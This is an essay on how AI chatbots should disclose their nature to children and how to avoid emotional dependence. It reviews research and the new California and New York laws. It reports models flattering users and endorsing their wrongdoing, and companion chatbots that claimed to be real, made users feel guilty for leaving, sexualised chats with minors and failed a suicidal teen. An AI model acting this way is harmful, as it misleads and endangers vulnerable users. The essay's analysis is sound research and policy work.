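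Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies and found that in eight of them, some children held two views of the chatbot at once. A child might explain that people had programmed it and then ask about its favourite colour. Only two studies reported children recognising disclaimers such as "As an AI language model", and neither found this in the youngest group, aged about 2 to 6. Jayathilake and Ma see the double view as a willing suspension of disbelief. That may fit older children, but the review also describes children who said a silent chatbot was hungry, tired or dead, and it is hard to know how many of them were pretending.

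### When to say it

A label at the start is the easiest option and probably the least effective. *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent* compared young children who met a robot introduced either as a machine or as a social being. The introduction only subtly changed their behaviour during a ten-minute game, mainly where they looked. The 14 explanations in the Dutch experiment had far more effect, perhaps because many of them came straight after the thing they explained. For example, after the robot told a story, the experimenter said that someone had put the story into its computer beforehand. Both studies measured effects only on the day, so nobody knows how long the effects of such explanations last.

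California's SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is an AI, along with a suggestion to take a break. If the count restarts with each session, a child who chats for half an hour every evening will never see the reminder. A child who does reach three hours probably needs the suggestion to take a break more than the reminder that the chatbot is an AI.

Reminders may also do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper by public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo. They point out that people with strong attachments to chatbots generally know what they are talking to. Some confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or turn the whole school against them. The researchers warn that telling a lonely person that their one source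 of support isn't human could make them feel lonelier and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts.

One result from the Valencia thesis fits this argument. Children who thought the assistant could not decide anything for itself were more likely to give it the password (57%) than children who thought it could (20%). But this was one of dozens of comparisons in a small sample, and could easily be due to chance. The opinion paper reports no experiment on reminders, and its argument concerns people who already know they are using a chatbot, which a 5-year-old may not know. According to Michigan State University (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't object to every reminder, and they want research into the best phrasing.

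Timed reminders have the advantage that regulators can check whether they appeared on schedule. If a company could suspend reminders whenever a conversation became emotional, its most attached users might never see one. A sensible compromise would be to keep the timed reminder but show it outside the conversation, and delay it for a few minutes if the child is in distress.

The least controversial time to tell a child is when the child asks. A chatbot should give a straight answer to a sincere "Are you real?", whatever character it is playing. But a child who is sure that Fluffo lives in the mountains has no reason to ask. Adults may not ask either. Gabo offered to say more about itself, and none of the supervising adults accepted, although 92% thought they might in future.

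A chatbot can also correct a child's mistaken assumption when it comes up. For example, a child might invite it to a birthday party, or ask whether it liked their drawing when it has no camera. Explaining in one sentence, right then, that it can't come to the party or see the drawing probably teaches the child more than a notice two hours later.

### Wording for ages 5, 10 and 15

The right wording depends on the product as well as the child. The version for a 5-year-old assumes a talking toy with a microphone but no camera:

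> I'm a computer that talks. I'm not a person or an animal. I can't see you, and I can't come and help you. If you're hurt or scared, tell a grown-up. You can turn me off whenever you like, and I won't be lonely.

The last sentence addresses a worry that children really have. One of the older Italian children who used the ordinary storytelling assistant thought it might have been sad when the child turned down its suggestion. A child who believes this may keep playing out of kindness.

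A 10-year-old can handle the idea that a fluent answer may be wrong, and needs to know about privacy:

> I'm an AI, a computer program that learned to write from huge amounts of text. I'm not a person, and I've never been to school or had a friend. I can be wrong even when I sound sure, so it's a good idea to check anything important. The company that runs me may keep what you tell me, so it's safer to leave out passwords and your address.

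A 15-year-old has probably heard all this before. The useful part is what it means for personal conversations:

> I'm an AI, so no person is writing these replies. I can sound like I understand you even when I don't, because I only know what you've told me. The company may store this chat, and its staff may be able to read it. I can help you think something through, but I can't see how you're doing or step in if things go badly.

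Makers would have to change any line that is untrue of their product, and wording can also go out of date. Children in the Dutch experiment heard that robots can only say what is in their computer, which was accurate for a robot with prepared lines. The same statement would mislead a child about a language model, which composes new sentences and can surprise its own developers. Gabo's claim that it does only what its makers created it to do has the same problem.

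The rest of the conversation must also be consistent with the disclosure. Sonia Tiwari, a children's media researcher, told the research organisation Children and Screens that some AI characters now say things like "Hmm, let me think" to seem more real, although the program has no need to hesitate aloud. Kim and colleagues found that 11- to 15-year-olds saw a chatbot as more human when it claimed to have feelings. If a chatbot says it is a computer but also sighs, hesitates and says it misses the child, its behaviour contradicts the disclosure, and the Robovie experiment suggests that many children will believe the behaviour.

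### Three hard cases

If a 5-year-old asks a chatbot, "Do you love me?", a yes would please the child, but nobody has good grounds for saying it, and the new laws in California and New York both bar chatbots from claiming human emotions. "As an AI language model, I do not experience love" is no better, because a 5-year-old will mostly hear a no.

A toy's reply could be short and kind, and make clear that the child has done nothing wrong: "I'm a talking computer, so I can't love people. All talking computers are like that. Who do you like to cuddle?" This is safe to say even if it is an open question whether machines have feelings, because love involves caring about a particular person over time and looking after them, which a toy can't do. The toy shouldn't add that Mummy loves the child, because it doesn't know the family and a mother's love is a painful subject for some children.

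When a child tells a chatbot, "You be the dragon," the child has set up the pretence and knows that it is one. Most children can tell a pretend object from a real one by about three or four, so a chatbot that plays the dragon does not deceive the child. If it broke off every few lines to mention that it is an AI, it would spoil the game and tell the child nothing new.

Feelings from a pretend game can carry over into real life, though. In a 1991 experiment, the psychologist Paul Harris and colleagues asked 4- and 6-year-olds to imagine a creature inside an empty box. The children knew they had made it up, but some still became wary of the box or went to check inside. A chatbot playing a dragon should therefore drop the role if the child seems frightened, sincerely asks whether the dragon is real, mentions a real injury or plans to try flying off the shed. It should also tell the child when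 the game is over.

But when a companion app supplies its own character, nobody has agreed to pretend, and the character has no natural end. Making the character non-human doesn't solve the problem, since Jayathilake and Ma found ten studies in which characters such as penguins and trees also encouraged children to see the chatbot as a social being.

New York's law makes no such distinction. The text from the New York State Senate covers any output suggesting that the chatbot is "a real or fictional individual or character" that is human, alive or has human emotions. This presumably includes a chatbot speaking as a hungry dragon, since the dragon is a fictional character that is alive. The law has no exception for games that a child starts. A cautious company could have the chatbot narrate ("The dragon opens one eye") instead of speaking as the dragon, which would keep most of the fun. Nobody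 can yet say whether the attorney general would require this or accept it.

A teenager who writes, "I know you're a bot, but I feel heard," already knows they are talking to an AI, so another reminder would add nothing. Tiwari compares such teenagers to people who eat crisps they know are bad for them. The comparison fits teenagers who are isolated and use a chatbot heavily, but feeling heard once after a bad day is hardly harmful.

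A teenager who says they feel heard by a chatbot is describing their own feelings, so the chatbot would be wrong as well as rude to dispute it. It can accept the remark and mention whichever of its limits is relevant to the conversation. If the teenager is describing a quarrel with a friend, for example, the chatbot can say that it has heard only one side and can't tell what the account leaves out. Disclosing this gives the teenager a reason to treat its advice about the friend with some care.

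### "I am not a person" and "I have no feelings"

New York's law bars outputs that deceive minors about a chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". An output counts as deceptive if it tends to mislead even "credulous and unthinking minors". The wording presupposes that chatbots are not sentient, meaning that they cannot have experiences that feel good or bad.

Some philosophers think it is an open question whether chatbots are conscious. David Chalmers argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were probably not conscious, but that their successors might be before long. Asking the chatbot doesn't help, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing and its developers can train it to claim or deny them. An early 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to claim confidently that they are or aren't conscious.

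The statement "I am not a person" is much easier to support than "I have no feelings", which may well be true too, but which nobody knows how to verify. To a child, a person is a human being, and no chatbot is one. Philosophers sometimes use "person" for any being with certain mental capacities, but "I'm not human" avoids that ambiguity.

There is a case for telling children flatly that a chatbot has no feelings. Disclosures that included this denial changed children's beliefs, while only calling a robot a machine did little. A false belief that a chatbot has feelings is also harmful if it makes a child afraid to say no to it or switch it off. Adults simplify less certain things for 5-year-olds every day. The case is weaker for a 15-year-old. A teenager who hears the denial as settled fact, and later reads that experts disagree, has a reason to doubt the chatbot's other statements about itself.

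A chatbot can often avoid the problem by being specific. It can tell a young child, "I won't be lonely when you turn me off." That covers what the child needs to know, and it is easier to defend than a general denial of feelings because an ordinary chatbot's language model doesn't process a conversation between messages. "I don't have feelings like yours" is less suitable for a 5-year-old, who may conclude that the chatbot has some other kind of feelings.

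An older child who asks directly could get a fuller answer: "I'm not human, and I don't have feelings the way you do. Some philosophers think it's an open question whether an AI could feel anything, and what I say about it isn't good evidence." This answer claims neither consciousness nor emotion, so it should be acceptable in California. It is riskier in New York, where a regulator could decide that mentioning the debate at all tends to mislead a credulous child about the chatbot's "non-sentient nature", even though the answer is true.

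## Emotional attachment and dependence

In 1956 the American social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how radio listeners and television viewers could feel that they knew performers who had never met them. One of their examples was *Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme in which a woman spoke tenderly to each listener as if he were the only one. Horton and Wohl called this bond a para-social relationship. They thought it mostly harmless, and pathological only when it replaced a person's own social life in defiance of reality.

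Unlike a radio host, a chatbot answers the individual child and may remember last week's conversation. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, note that some researchers therefore find "parasocial" too narrow a word for chatbots. But Horton and Wohl's distinction between a bond and a bond that replaces ordinary social life is still the right basis for a behavioural target.

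### Liking, bonds, attachment and dependence

A child who likes a chatbot enjoys talking to it. In a parasocial relationship, the child also feels they know the character and may wonder what it is doing between chats.

Attachment has a narrower meaning in developmental psychology than in everyday speech. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) summarises attachment theory, which holds that children stay close to their caregivers because they are too immature to deal with threats alone. A toddler runs to the caregiver when frightened, protests when the caregiver leaves, and explores more boldly when the caregiver is nearby. A chatbot can soothe a frightened child with words, but it can't pick the child up or notice a fever. Chatbot researchers often use "attachment" for any strong fondness, so a study that reports attachment may not have found that children treat a chatbot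 like a parent.

Emotional dependence is reliance on a system for comfort or company that is hard to give up and crowds out other sources. Screen time alone can't identify it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can accompany casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance or a more central role in managing emotions. Older adults differ greatly from children, but there is no obvious reason why minutes of use would be a better guide at 13.

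| State | Observable signs | What a target should forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Chooses the chatbot for fun and leaves it easily when dinner is ready | Nothing |
| Parasocial relationship | Gives it a nickname, tells it news, wonders about it between chats | Nothing about the bond itself |
| Attachment | Goes to it first when hurt or frightened; calms down only when it replies | Presenting itself as the child's protector or as a replacement for a parent |
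| Frequent use | Long or daily sessions, with sleep, school and friends intact | Nothing, though long use is a reason to look for other signs |
| Emotional dependence | Tries to cut down and fails; panics during an outage; gives up sleep, hobbies or friends | Encouraging reliance, discouraging other help, or making it harder to leave |

The last column lists things a chatbot does, because a company can't forbid a child to feel something. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that several teenagers with absent or hostile parents had built chatbots to act as a father or mother. Under the target, such a chatbot could play a kind father in a story, but it couldn't tell the teenager, outside the story, that it will keep them safe.

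### What children gain from fictional friends

Most young children have a favourite character, and researchers have studied children's bonds with characters for much longer than they have studied chatbots. Digital Wellness Lab describes a 2014 study in which Bond and Calvert surveyed parents of children aged 6 months to 8 years. The bond had three parts: the character comforted the child, the child treated it as a person, and the child believed it could exist in real life. A later study added a fourth, the child's belief that the character gets hungry or sleepy.

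Calvert and colleagues then tested whether such a bond helps children learn. In three studies published in 2020, children aged 4 to 6 played a maths game with Dora, from the cartoon *Dora the Explorer*, who asked them to add one to a number. A hidden researcher chose Dora's replies so that she seemed to understand their answers. Children who felt more friendship for Dora did better at the task, and in all three studies those who knew her better answered faster. Children also talked more about maths when Dora's replies responded to what they had said.

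Children answered just as quickly in a version of the game that had a responsive voice but no character. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from getting relevant replies, which a chatbot can give without becoming a child's friend. The researchers measured how close children already felt to Dora but did not try to change it, and fans of the programme may differ from other children in ways that help with sums. The tests came straight after the game, so the researchers could not tell whether the learning lasted.

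Research with Elinor, a character from American public television, supports the same conclusion. Ying Xu, Mark Warschauer and colleagues enabled Elinor to ask children science questions and respond to their answers. Children answered 93% of the questions and learned more than children who watched an episode without any interaction. Their advantage over children who watched Elinor only pretend to respond was marginal.

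Characters can influence children's moral judgments as well as their maths, so a character that children listen to needs good values too. In a 2018 study that the same review describes, a talking doll changed some children's answers about whether it was all right to tease another child, though it could not get them to open a forbidden box.

A rule against every bond would therefore forbid something ordinary in childhood and sometimes useful. The Dora studies do not show that a bond with a chatbot is safe over months of private conversation, since each child met Dora briefly and with researchers nearby.

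### From bond to dependence

The argument for a target against dependence is that children form bonds with responsive systems, some of these bonds become dependence, and dependence harms a child's development. Makers can prevent dependence through design, so on this argument they should.

There is little doubt that users form bonds with responsive systems. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, a quarter of the children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, or about 8% of all 9- to 17-year-olds in the sample, said that it sometimes understood them better than most people do. Users can form these bonds even when they know the system is artificial. In one account from Namvarpour, Chang and Razi's collection, a user felt guilty about pursuing somebody at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, which the user knew was not real.

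The most detailed evidence that bonds can turn into dependence comes from Reddit posts. Namvarpour and colleagues searched the site's Character.AI forum from January 2023 to April 2025 for words such as "addict", "attach" and "unhealthy", and kept 318 posts by 291 users who gave their age as 13 to 17. They looked for six features that psychologists use to identify behavioural addictions, such as compulsive gambling. The table gives the most common example of each feature, with two for conflict.

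| Feature | What the teenagers described | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustration at being unable to stop | 18.9% |
| Conflict | Putting the app before everything else | 12.6% |
| Salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts) | Feeling attached to a character | 13.5% |
| Withdrawal | Distress when updates changed or removed characters | 6.9% |
| Relapse | Quitting and then returning | 4.7% |
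| Tolerance (needing more over time) | Use that began casually and grew | 4.1% |
| Mood modification | Using the app to feel better | 4.1% |

Some of the posts are alarming. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, another had skipped classes to chat, and a third had stopped drawing and writing fan fiction because all of that creative effort went into the bot. Not every item in the table is a sign of dependence, though. Feeling attached to a character or using a story to cheer oneself up can be part of an ordinary bond, while failing to stop and giving up hobbies are much closer to the definition of dependence.

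The percentages don't measure how common dependence is among teenagers, because the researchers searched for posts about it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi's later study is larger, with 3,930 posts, but it has the same limitation, and the posters' ages are less certain. An AI model labeled posts as probably written by teenagers based on clues such as mentions of school. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of its "teen" labels were right, but it missed around a quarter of the posts it should have labeled "teen".

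Some minors clearly do become emotionally dependent on chatbots, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for how many, because the available surveys measure something broader. In the Common Sense Media survey, 20% of children who used AI said that going without it for a month would be hard, including 4% who said very hard. Among daily users, 42% said it would be hard. The survey's definition of AI included search summaries and homework help, so many of these children may have been thinking of schoolwork. Huang and colleagues classed 17% of Chinese adolescents as dependent on AI in early 2022 and 24% later that year, but they counted voice assistants and other kinds of AI as well as chatbots.

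### Harm to development

Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, argues that teenagers learn to manage relationships through emotionally charged moments with friends, partners and family. In ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), Ha calls these moments "little building blocks" for later life. A teenager who takes every quarrel to a chatbot may have fewer such moments. This hypothesis is sensible, but testing it would require following teenagers for years and measuring how they handle disagreement.

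Huang and colleagues' study is the closest thing to a test. It followed 3,843 adolescents, aged 13 on average, from the spring school term of 2022 to the autumn term. The researchers used a cross-lagged model, which predicts each autumn score from both spring scores:

dependence in autumn = *a* × dependence in spring + *b* × distress in spring + error

distress in autumn = *c* × distress in spring + *d* × dependence in spring + error

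Here "distress" means anxiety and depression. If distressed adolescents become dependent, *b* should be positive, and if dependence makes adolescents distressed, *d* should be. Huang and colleagues found a positive *b* but no significant *d*. Distressed adolescents seemed to become more dependent partly because they used AI to escape problems and meet social needs, but not because they used it for entertainment or practical tasks.

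Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary for now. Their data count against the simplest version of the fear, but they come from two measurements about half a year apart, taken before current chatbots existed. About 1,200 adolescents dropped out between the two, and they differed slightly from those who stayed in anxiety, depression and dependence. The study measured anxiety and depression, but Ha worries about social skills, which could suffer even in a teenager who feels content.

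Other studies measured adolescents only once, so they can show who is dependent but not why. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that those who had experienced emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. In *Adolescent Engagement with Conversational AI*, Vorac, Schmidtova and colleagues surveyed 42,772 Czech pupils aged 13 to 17 and found the most friend-like use among those with low self-esteem. Most of the associations in *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* were small. Taken with the Chinese results, these studies suggest that distress often comes first, which would make emotional use of AI a useful warning sign. Tracy Vaillancourt, who co-authored a study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, says in the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional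 support may signal youth distress* that such use is a good opening for a conversation without judgement.

Even if distress comes first, dependence may still make things worse for a particular child. Government Technology's *California Lawmakers Worry AI Chatbots Harming Teens* recounts how Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a ten-month relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, said that the chatbot sexually groomed him, urged him to "come home" to it and never referred him to a crisis line. A single case can't show how often dependence leads to serious harm, and this one also involved alleged failures that would be unacceptable with any child, dependent or not.

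### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The best-known experiment on dependence involved only adults. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have chatted more. The random assignments had smaller and less consistent effects. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence, which is some evidence against the idea that confiding in a chatbot is what makes people depend on it.

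The trial can't show how large any of these effects would be in a 13-year-old, or even whether they would go in the same direction. It had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Above all, it can't test for harm to development. An adult who chats instead of seeing friends for a month still knows how to make up after a quarrel, but a child may not have learned this yet.

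A longer study of adults was also inconclusive. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 people in four Western countries for 12 months. Greater chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader, more stable measure, feeling disconnected predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected.

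### Whether design can prevent dependence

No published trial seems to have given minors two versions of a chatbot and measured their dependence months later. Kim and colleagues call conversational style a key influence on emotional dependence, but their experiment recorded first impressions of short scripts.

The forum posts describe features that makers could change. Some users said their characters acted upset when told the user would be away for a while. The platform could also cause distress. One user had a panic attack after waking to find the site down, and others grieved when an update changed a character's familiar phrases and emojis. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, likewise found that changes in a companion's behaviour could hurt users who had grown used to its affection.

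Namvarpour and colleagues also asked why teenagers stopped using the app. Some realised that it was harming them, some became busy with friends or other offline activities, and some left because of new restrictions. A maker directly controls only the restrictions. A chatbot can't provide offline friends, but it can perhaps help a teenager notice a problem.

Design can probably reduce dependence, though nobody knows by how much. A target against making children feel guilty for leaving a conversation is justified even without better evidence, because children lose nothing of value when a chatbot stops pretending to be hurt. Taking away something children value, such as an entire product, requires stronger evidence.

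### Should minors have companion chatbots at all?

For *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), Common Sense Media worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other AI companions. Testers easily obtained sexual role-play and dangerous advice, and the characters claimed to be real despite disclaimers. Common Sense Media rated the companions an "unacceptable" risk to minors and says nobody under 18 should use them.

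A company could fix these serious failures and still have a product that children become dependent on. The case for a permanent ban therefore rests on dependence, where the assessment relies on expert judgement rather than measurements. Common Sense Media doesn't quite ask for a permanent ban, though. Robb and Mann repeated the recommendation for companions "at least in their current form". In 2026 the organisation also supported New York's bill, which bars features that simulate companionship but leaves the chatbots available. For apps such as Replika, the effect may be similar to a ban, because they are built around companionship.

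A second position would allow companions with limits. California's new law takes this approach, with time limits for minors and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI supported the law because it combines protection with "continued access to useful AI tools". Ambrose also prefers safeguards against documented harms over blanket bans. Some of the young people in Namvarpour, Chang and Razi's study also wanted sensible limits and no sexual content, but with continued access to the comfort and creativity they valued.

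Time limits are a blunt way to prevent dependence because they only restrict how long a child uses the system. A limit might interrupt a contented teenager during a long story, and do nothing for one who chats for only an hour a day but has stopped confiding in anyone else. Time limits make more sense for protecting sleep and homework.

Limits on features also have drawbacks. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that New York's bill would effectively eliminate tutors that adapt to the pupil and special-education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate learners. It also warned that minors might move to foreign or underground services. CCIA's members would have to comply with the law, and the association offered predictions rather than data. However, a regulator could check whether minors move to such services.

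A third option is supervised use for a particular need. A shy 14-year-old might spend six weeks rehearsing with an AI system how to join a conversation at lunch, while a school counsellor sets the goal and asks how the real attempts went. The Reporter for Kids, a news outlet, reports a possible benefit in a study of more than 10,000 teenagers who used a conversational app designed for the purpose. It also reports that teenagers with mental health difficulties show more signs of emotional dependence, so the teenagers who could benefit most may also need the most supervision.

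But supervision would end some of the uses that teenagers value most. In Namvarpour, Chang and Razi's study, one user described trying out different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than doing so with a person. That user might never have started if a parent had been reading the chats. Many of the others had turned to a chatbot because they had no adult they could tell.

For young children, the first position looks right. They are the most likely to believe that a character has feelings, and the learning studies suggest that they can get much of the benefit from a responsive tutor or a game. The choice is harder for teenagers. Banning companion apps would leave general assistants, which can play the same role, so lawmakers would need rules about how AI systems behave anyway. A ban would add less protection if those rules worked, but it may be the only effective protection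 if they fail, provided that teenagers don't go elsewhere.

### What happened at Character.AI

After several lawsuits, Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chat by November 25, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. It limited them to two hours a day in the meantime, according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*, and promised a separate product for minors. In a statement quoted in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, the company apologised to its young users but called the change "the right thing to do".

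Child-safety advocates praised the decision, while Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would check ages. Those doubts seem justified. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, describes weak enforcement that users can get around by giving a false age, and reports anecdotal evidence that minors still get in.

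No published study seems to have measured what the ban did to teenagers' sleep, mood, friendships or use of other chatbots, and there are only scattered accounts. One user in Namvarpour, Chang and Razi's study had used an app to manage their mental health but lost access because they were a minor. Another stopped using a platform rather than let it scan their face. In Child Mags' *How do teens really use AI companions?*, researchers regret that the ban also ended playful and creative experiments. Forum posts from before the ban hint at how teenagers respond to restrictions. Some teenagers took restrictions as a reason to quit, while six of the 318 posts mentioned trying similar sites.

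A company that removes an AI companion can at least do it gently. Character.AI gave its young users about four weeks' notice. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi suggest letting users keep a copy of their conversations and giving them emotional as well as technical support for leaving. For a teenager who depends on a character, these measures would help more than notice.

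## Warmth, flattery and memory

A chatbot can tell an upset child "That sounds hard" without claiming anything about itself, but if it says "I hate that this happened to you", it claims to have a feeling. Whether developers can remove such claims and keep the kindness depends on which features of a reply make a child feel close to a chatbot.

In their study of Reddit posts, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi propose three features of companion chatbots. The chatbot's replies fit what the user has just written, it seems to share a past with the user, and it seems to be someone with a stable name, personality and feelings. A film character has a personality but can't reply. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist, could reply but kept no lasting history. Current companion chatbots combine all three.

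### Where the three components come from

The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and screened them for attachment, overuse and signs of a teenage author. They then had an AI model copy out relevant passages and kept only those that matched the post's text word for word, which left 17,053 passages from 3,930 posts. Software grouped passages with similar meanings, and two of the researchers read the groups and settled on 53 topics in seven themes. About 38% of the passages did not fit any group.

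The two most common themes were the downsides of heavy use, such as guilt, stigma and neglected schoolwork (1,730 posts), and the comfort of a listener who is always available (1,553 posts).

Some accounts are encouraging. One user practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another found it easier to describe panic through a roleplay scene than to explain it directly. Other accounts are disturbing. A character set up as a parent kept turning the relationship sexual, and another chatbot kept using sexual language after the user said they were underage. Some users noticed their own personalities becoming more like those of the characters they played.

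The three components are an interpretation of these accounts. The study didn't vary the components separately, so it can't show how much each contributes to a bond. Other researchers have tested parts of the idea in experiments.

### Responsive replies

Much of a chatbot's usefulness comes from fitting its replies to the child's own words, as the maths game with Dora suggested. Without such replies, it would be a worse tutor and listener. But fitting replies to the child's words can turn into sycophancy, meaning undue agreement or flattery.

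Early research on sycophancy focused on whether a model would agree with false factual claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model approves of the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. For example, if someone says, "I think I did something wrong," a sycophantic model might reply that they did what was right for them.

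Preference training can greatly amplify a taste for flattery. Suppose judges compare a flattering reply with an honest one and pick the flattering one 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score it about 0.4 points higher. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the idealised version of this method,

odds after training = odds before training × e^(score gap / β)

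where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the two replies were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, the odds of the flattering one become about 58 to 1. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and developers can tell judges to mark flattery down, but a mild taste among judges can still become a strong habit in the model.

In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Forum users had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models cleared 51% of them on average. In the version of the study published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did across a wider set of questions. Newer models may behave differently.

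In the most realistic experiment, 800 adults discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change. When other participants only imagined themselves in a dispute they read about, the differences were 62% and 28%.

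These figures compare a flattering chatbot with a critical one. Nobody in the live experiment talked to a chatbot that weighed both sides, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot talking people into feeling guilty. Nobody independently judged the real quarrels either, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers measured intentions straight after the chat, in adults with an average age in the mid-thirties. Children have less experience of quarrels to set against bad advice, so they might be more easily swayed, but the study didn't test this.

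Participants thought the flattering version gave better answers and were 13% more willing to use it again, which gives companies a reason to keep the flattery. They also called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical version. Warning people may not help much. The Decoder reports that telling participants a reply came from an AI did not change the effect, and Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that sycophantic replies influence even people who recognise them as sycophantic. A chatbot that has told a child it is an AI could therefore still mislead the child about a quarrel.

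For the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also rewrote each reply to sound like a close friend. The friendlier tone did not change people's views of who was right. In the plain tone, people thought the flattering replies showed more integrity than the critical ones, but judging by the study's estimates, this advantage almost disappeared in the friendly tone. If the same is true of children, a friendly tone could make an honest reply easier for them to accept.

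Developers may find warmth and flattery hard to separate. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi cite evidence that training a model to be warmer can also make it more sycophantic, so a company that trains for warmth should also test for flattery.

### Praise, feelings and beliefs

A target for reducing sycophancy should still let a chatbot be encouraging. Suppose a 13-year-old has been left out of a friend's sleepover and shows a chatbot the message they plan to send the friend. The chatbot could praise the message, acknowledge the hurt or agree that the friend is cruel, and each needs a different justification.

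| Response | What justifies it | Justified example | Sycophantic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Something the child did that the chatbot can see | "You told her what upset you without insulting her." | "You're the best friend anyone could have." |
| Validating a feeling | The child has expressed the feeling | "It hurts to be left out." | "If you're this angry, she must have done something awful." |
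| Endorsing a belief | Evidence that the belief is true | "If she lied to you about it, that was unfair." | "She's obviously jealous of you." |

A chatbot can acknowledge that a child feels hurt by a friend without taking sides, because the child can be hurt whether or not the friend meant any harm. Agreeing with what the child believes about the friend is riskier, since the chatbot has heard only one account of what happened.

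Automatically disagreeing with the child would be no better, because sometimes the child is right and the chatbot should say so. If the child says that the friend has been hitting them, urging them to see the friend's point of view is bad advice.

New York's law bans "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either. The version of California's SB 1119 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026 defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement. A regulator would have needed evidence about engagement to apply that definition. The signed law's test of whether praise is out of proportion to the context is easier to apply, because a reader can usually judge it from the conversation.

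### Unprompted questions about emotions

New York also bars "unprompted or unsolicited" questions or remarks about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. The rule's purpose is sensible. If a 10-year-old asks for help with fractions and the chatbot answers, "You've seemed sad lately. Want to talk?", it starts an intimate conversation the child didn't ask for.

Suppose the child asks about fractions and adds, "I hate school now." A teacher would probably ask what had happened. If a chatbot asked the same question, it could be seen as responding directly to the child's remark or as going beyond the request for help with fractions. The text from the New York State Senate doesn't settle this, and it has no exception for questions meant to find out whether a child is safe. A cautious company might have its chatbot explain the fractions and ignore the remark about school.

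A better rule would let a chatbot ask about a feeling if the child has just expressed or hinted at it and the answer could change how the chatbot helps. The chatbot could ask once and then follow the child's lead. This rule would still exclude the remark about seeming sad lately, but it would let a chatbot ask a child who failed a test whether they are afraid to go home.

### A remembered past

The teenagers in Namvarpour, Chang and Razi's study often worked hard to preserve their shared past with a chatbot. They wrote biographies, corrected the chatbot when it forgot details, and copied old conversations into new accounts. One teenager sometimes had trouble telling whether a memory came from real life or from a chat.

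New York's law bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters if the minor provided it more than twelve hours ago or in any previous session. The law doesn't define a session, so if closing and reopening the app starts a new one, information could become unusable within minutes.

According to LaCasse, Governor Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health. But this part of the law restricts using the information, not storing it. It prevents a chatbot from acting like a friend who remembers, but protects the child's privacy less than Hochul suggested.

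Suppose a 9-year-old tells a general assistant on Monday that their grandfather has died, then returns on Tuesday for help with a family tree. An assistant that can't use Monday's conversation might ask what the grandfather does for a living. One that can use it might let the child choose which relatives to start with, but even this considerate use of memory would break New York's rule.

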